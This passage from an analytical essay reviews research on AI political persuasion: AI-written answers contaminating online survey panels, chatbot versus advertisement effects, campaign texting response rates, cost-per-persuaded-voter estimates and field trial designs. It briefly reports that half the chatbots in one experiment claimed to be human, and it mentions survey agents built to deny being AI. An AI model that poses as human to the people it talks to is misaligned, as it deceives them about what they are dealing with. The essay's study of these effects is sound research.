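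The choice of platform matters far more than these refinements. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports on a survey about drones given to 250 Americans in the summer of 2025. It estimates that AI wrote at least one answer for under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. When the researchers asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they found no sign that any of them had. Groups of 50 give only rough percentages, but sampling error could not explain a gap that wide. An AI persuasion study on Mechanical Turk would now need strong proof that its participants were people.

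Conversation studies have some protection. The researchers who compared AI with human persuaders disabled copying and pasting and removed people who failed an engagement screener, and the petition studies included a test for bots. These measures slow cheating but don't prevent it. Participants can still read a number off another screen and enter it by hand, and in Sehgal's records about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers. Prolific's detector covers only open-ended questions. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) explains that most detection tools work on long texts, but participants in a chat often type only a line or two.

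The risk of losing payment doesn't deter people much either. Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a recorded payment decision and came from studies whose instructions clearly banned AI. Because a small number of panel members produce most of these submissions, Sehgal and colleagues recommend tracking each person's record across studies as well as checking individual answers.

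Fully automated respondents also seem to be rare so far. Sehgal and colleagues cite a 2026 study that puts them at no more than 1% on most platforms, although its lead author is the Prolific employee who also signed the reply to Westwood. Xu and Malkin found none among their participants in 2025. When the two researchers tested agents from Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, the agents often admitted to being AI and declined surveys meant for people. Asking respondents whether they are AI may therefore catch some agents, but not those built to deny it.

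If AI writes only 1% of the answers, it can't change an average much. Even if persuasion moved every AI-written rating by 100 points, an effect of 9.4 points would be measured as 10.3. AI-written ratings unaffected by the conversation would have to make up a quarter of the sample to hide a quarter of the effect. However, the records behind the 1% figure end in February 2026, and agents that can use a browser have become easier to get since Xu and Malkin ran their survey.

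## Representative samples, field trials and people who can decline to take part

Most people a campaign wants to persuade have never joined a survey panel, and nobody pays them to hear its arguments. They can delete a text message or close a chat window. To measure AI's effect on them, researchers would have to sample people at random instead of taking volunteers, and leave them free to ignore the AI. Very few studies have done either, but those that have suggest that the freedom to ignore the AI matters far more than the makeup of the sample.

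### Representative samples

No published experiment seems to have had a chatbot argue with a probability sample, so nobody can yet compare the effect on such a sample with the effect on a panel for the same question. Karlsen's *Generative AI and Opinion Formation* comes closest, with an experiment within a representative survey of Norwegian citizens. Participants got information about the British electoral system from ChatGPT, Wikipedia or online newspapers. Karlsen chose the topic because most Norwegians recognise it but have no strong feelings about it. About a third of participants formed an opinion afterwards, and ChatGPT was slightly less effective than Wikipedia at helping them form one. Some of the ChatGPT answers were politically slanted, and these polarised participants along ideological lines.

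If that last result holds up, it counts against the idea that people of all political views respond alike to the same text. But these are preliminary results from a conference abstract, and researchers often call quota samples "representative" too. Forming a first opinion about a foreign voting system is also different from changing your mind in an argument.

The best substitute is a quota sample, such as the one DiGiuseppe and Robison used to test warnings about AI bias. Among participants who received no warning, agreement with a mistaken belief fell by the equivalent of 30 points out of 100. This can't be compared with the British effect of 9.4 points, because everyone in the sample began with a mistaken belief and talked to a persuasive AI. The participants came from Prolific, so the sample still left out people who had never joined a panel.

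### Chatbots and campaign advertisements

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) starts from political scientist John Zaller's 1992 point that voters must receive a message before they can accept or reject it. Ordinary persuasion experiments measure only acceptance, because everyone in them has already agreed to receive the message. Chen and colleagues measured acceptance in two experiments with 10,417 people on Prolific, then tried to estimate what it would cost to get voters to listen.

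The first experiment, in December 2024, was about whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Some participants discussed this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the lower fees. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, and a comparison group watched an unrelated video. Claude moved opinion by 0.36 steps on a five-step scale and the teacher by 0.35, or about 9 points each on a 0 to 100 scale. About 5 points of each effect remained after five weeks. Half of the chatbots claimed to be human, which made no detectable difference.

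The 9-point effect is close to the British average of 9.4, which was also measured by comparing people who had a persuasive conversation with people who did not. This is some evidence that American and British panel members respond similarly on policy questions, though the evidence covers only one issue and one model.

In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced the long video with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. They also added two issues, the minimum wage and transgender people's use of public toilets, and used a newer Claude model. The advertisements and the chatbot did equally well at winning people over to the position they argued for, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. On the full opinion scale, the advertisements did about 1.5 points better.

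Newer models have since been more persuasive than an advertisement. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two larger experiments on Prolific with 19,145 people. In August 2025, four models raised support for lower college fees by an average of 20.3 percentage points, and an advertisement raised it by 13.5, both compared with people who watched a non-political video.

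In the same experiment, Chen, Kalla and Le tested the advice to lead with facts, using the exact instruction that had worked best in Britain. On average it made no clear difference, but it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. So the ranking of persuasion methods can change with the model, even when all the participants come from one panel.

In that experiment, a technical fault made the advertisement against a higher minimum wage appear as a blank page, so the researchers borrowed its effect, 9.7 percentage points, from the earlier study. When they reweighted the earlier participants to resemble the new ones on ten traits, the estimate fell to 5.9. The drop is odd because both groups came from Prolific and differed only slightly on those traits. If a single trait caused it, and the share of people with that trait differed by 10 percentage points between the groups,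 the advertisement's effect would have to differ by 38 percentage points between people with and without the trait. Several traits that strongly change the effect could together have caused the drop, but it seems more likely that the adjustment was unstable. I wouldn't take the drop as evidence that small differences between samples change the effect this much.

### Paid to finish or free to ignore

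A persuasion experiment on a panel estimates the effect on people who are paid to finish a conversation. A campaign cares about the effect on everyone it approaches. Let $r$ be the share of those people who engage with the AI, $E$ the average effect on them, and $D$ the average effect on everyone else. Then

$$\text{effect on everyone approached} = rE + (1-r)D .$$

If people who ignore the AI are unaffected, $D$ is zero and the effect is $rE$. On a panel, $r$ is close to 1 because nearly everyone who starts a conversation finishes it, but outside panels $r$ is tiny.

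Chen and colleagues tried to recruit people through advertisements on Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. They first spent $199.74 on advertisements inviting people to talk to a chatbot without payment, which produced 55 conversations in which the person wrote at least one message. They then offered $1 for a conversation. 8,253 users saw that advertisement, and it led to 102 conversations with at least one message from the user, 73 of which had at least two.

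Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, the group Defend Our Courts used a chatbot from the company Convos to text voters the group had identified as undecided. The chatbot offered to answer questions about Chris Taylor, the liberal candidate. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded (*Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*, 2026). Deseret News (2026) reports a similar number of conversations, so a single reply may have counted as a conversation.

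Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, quotes a partner at another vendor, Vector Political, who said his firm had sent 2.5 million texts that year, had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, and had a response rate of 5% to 10%. That is only about one conversation per 100 texts, which could fit the response rate if many people received several texts, or if most of those who responded wrote something like "stop" and never had a conversation.

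| Approach | People or messages | Engaged | Rate | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | 8,253 people | 102 conversations with at least one message | 1.2% | Independent researchers |
| The same advertisement | 8,253 people | 73 conversations with at least two messages | 0.9% | Independent researchers |
| Texts to Wisconsin voters | 1.1 million people | 10,000 responses | 0.9% | The group that sent them |
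| Vector Political's texts | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations | 0.8% to 1.2% | The vendor |

Only one of these sources is independent, but all of the rates are close to 1%, and the campaign and the vendor had no obvious reason to understate theirs.

We can use these rates to estimate the effect of the Wisconsin texts. Suppose everyone who responded had a conversation as persuasive as those in Chen's first experiment, which raised support by about 5 percentage points a month later, relative to an unrelated video. If the texts had no effect on anyone else, the average effect across all recipients would be 0.009 × 5, or about 0.045 percentage points, which is about 500 people out of 1.1 million. By the same calculation, an effect of 9.4 points on the opinion scale becomes less than 0.1 points.

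The average effect is about a hundred times smaller among people who can ignore a text than among paid participants, whereas the errors from unrepresentative panels were mostly a quarter of the effect or less. Campaigns could still do better than these texts did. If 10% of voters had a real conversation, the average effect would be half a percentage point, enough to decide a very close election.

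The calculation also applies only to campaigns that contact strangers. A company that slanted its own popular chatbot wouldn't need to contact anyone. In the British survey by Luettgau and colleagues, 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to look into politics or current affairs before the 2024 election. If slanted answers moved these people by 9.4 points, the average across all voters would be 1.2 points, about 14 times the effect of the texts. The 9.4-point figure is probably too high, since someone who asks a quick question about a party's tax policy doesn't sit through a nine-minute argument. But the estimate suggests that a campaign's low response rate can't tell us how much influence the chatbots people already use could have.

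### What it costs to persuade someone

Chen and colleagues combined the cost of starting a conversation with their estimate that it persuades 5% of people in the long run.

| How people are recruited | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded person |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid invitation on Meta | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta invitation offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

The version of the study published in 2026 puts the cost of AI persuasion at $48 to $75, compared with $100 for campaign advertisements, according to PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy*. AI seems cheaper, but this depends almost entirely on how the researchers estimated the cost of advertising.

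Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the video's 5-percentage-point effect in their experiment would remain on YouTube, where viewers are free to look away. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer, 1%, which reduces the effect to 0.05 percentage points. They also assumed that 1,000 showings of an advertisement cost $50, the price campaign professionals reported from the 2024 election, although Google's figures were between $2.70 and $8.10. Under these assumptions, 1,000 showings persuade an average of half a person, so each persuaded voter costs $100.

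If they had used the median answer of 14%, 1,000 showings would have persuaded seven people at about $7 each, far less than with any of the chatbots. The researchers also assumed that the chatbot would be just as persuasive outside the experiment as in it. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, each persuaded person would cost between about $340 and $530. That figure of 14% is probably too low for a chatbot, because someone who types replies must be paying some attention. Chen and colleagues state these assumptions openly and call their work a bounding exercise. But I don't think it shows that AI is cheaper than advertising, or even which of the two is more likely to be cheaper.

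The estimated cost for paid Meta users also depends on what counts as a conversation. It rises from $53 to about $73 if we count only conversations in which the person wrote at least two messages. A university ran these advertisements, and it may have attracted more people than a political campaign would.

Newer models might cut the cost per persuaded person by about a third, if their larger immediate effects last equally well. Finding enough people would still be difficult. Prolific has around 110,000 active members in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them would persuade about 5,500. Showing the paid Meta advertisement to 130 million American adults would persuade about 57,000, even if every conversation were as effective as those on the panel.

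The study calls these people "votes", but it measured opinions about policies. A voter who comes to support lower college fees for immigrants may still vote for the same candidate. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found no evidence that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were correlated, so the conversations that change opinions most may not be the ones that change what people do.

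### The missing field trial

No independent study has measured whether AI texts change votes. Taylor won in Wisconsin by a large margin, but without a randomly chosen group of voters who received no texts, we can't tell whether the chatbot contributed. The head of Convos described his product to Javaid as "the greatest volunteer you've ever had". His company says it worked on ten campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026, and that it had reached about half that number by July. These figures are evidence that campaigns want the product, but they don't show whether it persuades voters.

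Others in the industry are doubtful. Jessica Alter, who chairs a group that helps Democrats with digital marketing, said political texts worked until campaigns overused them, and that AI is a poor way to rescue a channel people already hate. Some of the other sceptics run traditional texting companies, so they have a commercial interest too.

Researchers have run good field experiments on texting, but people wrote the messages. *A Digital Field Experiment Reveals Large Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting* found that texts from friends were effective at getting people to vote, but recipients have no such relationship with a stranger's chatbot. The "large-scale natural field experiment" cited in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* was a 2007 study of charitable giving that did not involve AI.

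That paper does compare an AI with professional fundraisers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a British firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The money was real and the canvassers were experienced, but the participants were still paid Prolific members. A street canvasser has to get people to stop first, whereas the experiment provided both the AI and the canvassers with people to talk to. The researchers say that the long conversations in their studies would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

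### How people judge a campaign that uses AI

The Wisconsin calculation assumed that the texts had no effect on people who ignored them. That may be wrong, because those people might think less of a campaign for using a chatbot.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to judge a described campaign contact on an issue they cared about. They randomly varied whether the contact aimed to inform or to persuade, and whether it came from a human campaigner or an AI chatbot. In both countries, people judged the AI version to be less acceptable, less beneficial and more of a threat to their freedom to form their own opinions. They also trusted the organisation behind it less and were more inclined to avoid future campaign contact. People reacted in the same five ways to contact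 that openly aimed to persuade rather than inform, whether it came from a human or a chatbot.

The AI version did not, however, consistently make people less willing to take part, and persuasive intent did so only in Britain. Perhaps few people wanted to talk to any campaign, so their willingness could not fall much further. People were also imagining the encounter, and they may respond differently when a real chatbot contacts them. The study is better evidence that AI outreach could harm a campaign's reputation than that it would reduce the response rate.

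Even a small backlash could matter, because so many people receive the message and so few reply. In the Wisconsin example, the conversations persuaded 500 people and nearly 1.1 million others didn't respond. If the text had turned one in 2,200 of those who didn't respond against Taylor, it would have cancelled out the gain. The text could also have helped Taylor among people who never replied. It named the candidate and mentioned that the election was on Tuesday, which some of them may have found a useful reminder.

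### Are the people who reply easier to persuade?

The calculation so far applies the panel's effect to people who choose to talk to a campaign's chatbot. They could be easier to persuade than panel members, since someone who replies to a political text is willing to hear more. But they may also be unusually interested in politics, and in the election experiments people more involved in politics were persuaded less. Some will be supporters whose views can't shift much further towards the campaign, and others will be opponents who want to argue. In Britain, opponents shifted more than average, but they had agreed to a polite ten-minute chat.

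The only direct evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who compared transcripts of conversations on Prolific with those on Meta. They concluded that panel members were more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than people recruited through the advertisements. If so, multiplying the response rate by the panel's effect overstates what a campaign can achieve. But the cost estimates are based on the assumption that the panel's effect also applies to people on Meta. Transcripts also can't replace a measure of opinion, because how much someone writes may not reflect whether she changed her mind.

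PsyPost also suggests that people may have trusted the chatbot more because it was part of a scientific study. If so, a campaign's chatbot might persuade less, even if the same people talked to it.

Researchers could find out whether willing people are easier to persuade by varying what they offer. Suppose they invite a random sample of the public to chat, and offer $20 to a randomly chosen half. Everyone who starts is then randomly assigned to a persuasive AI or a non-political one. Say, with invented figures, that 2% of people talk without payment and the persuasive AI moves them 10 points relative to the non-political chat. With payment, 12% talk and the average effect is 6 points. If the first 2% would also have moved 10 points when paid, the effect on the additional 10% is

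$$\frac{12 \times 6 - 2 \times 10}{10} = 5.2 \text{ points}.$$

The people who needed no payment would then be almost twice as persuadable as those who needed it. The researchers could check whether the money itself had changed how people responded by surprising some of the unpaid volunteers with $20 before the conversation began.

Assigning people to a persuasive or non-political chatbot after they reply also makes a field trial far more practical. A trial comparing voters who received a text with voters who didn't would need about 19 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.045 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point difference among people who reply would take only about 1,600 in each group. The Wisconsin campaign had enough replies to do this, provided that about a third of the people who replied also answered a later survey. Such a trial would miss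 any backlash among people who don't reply, and detecting a backlash of one in 2,200 would again take tens of millions of people.
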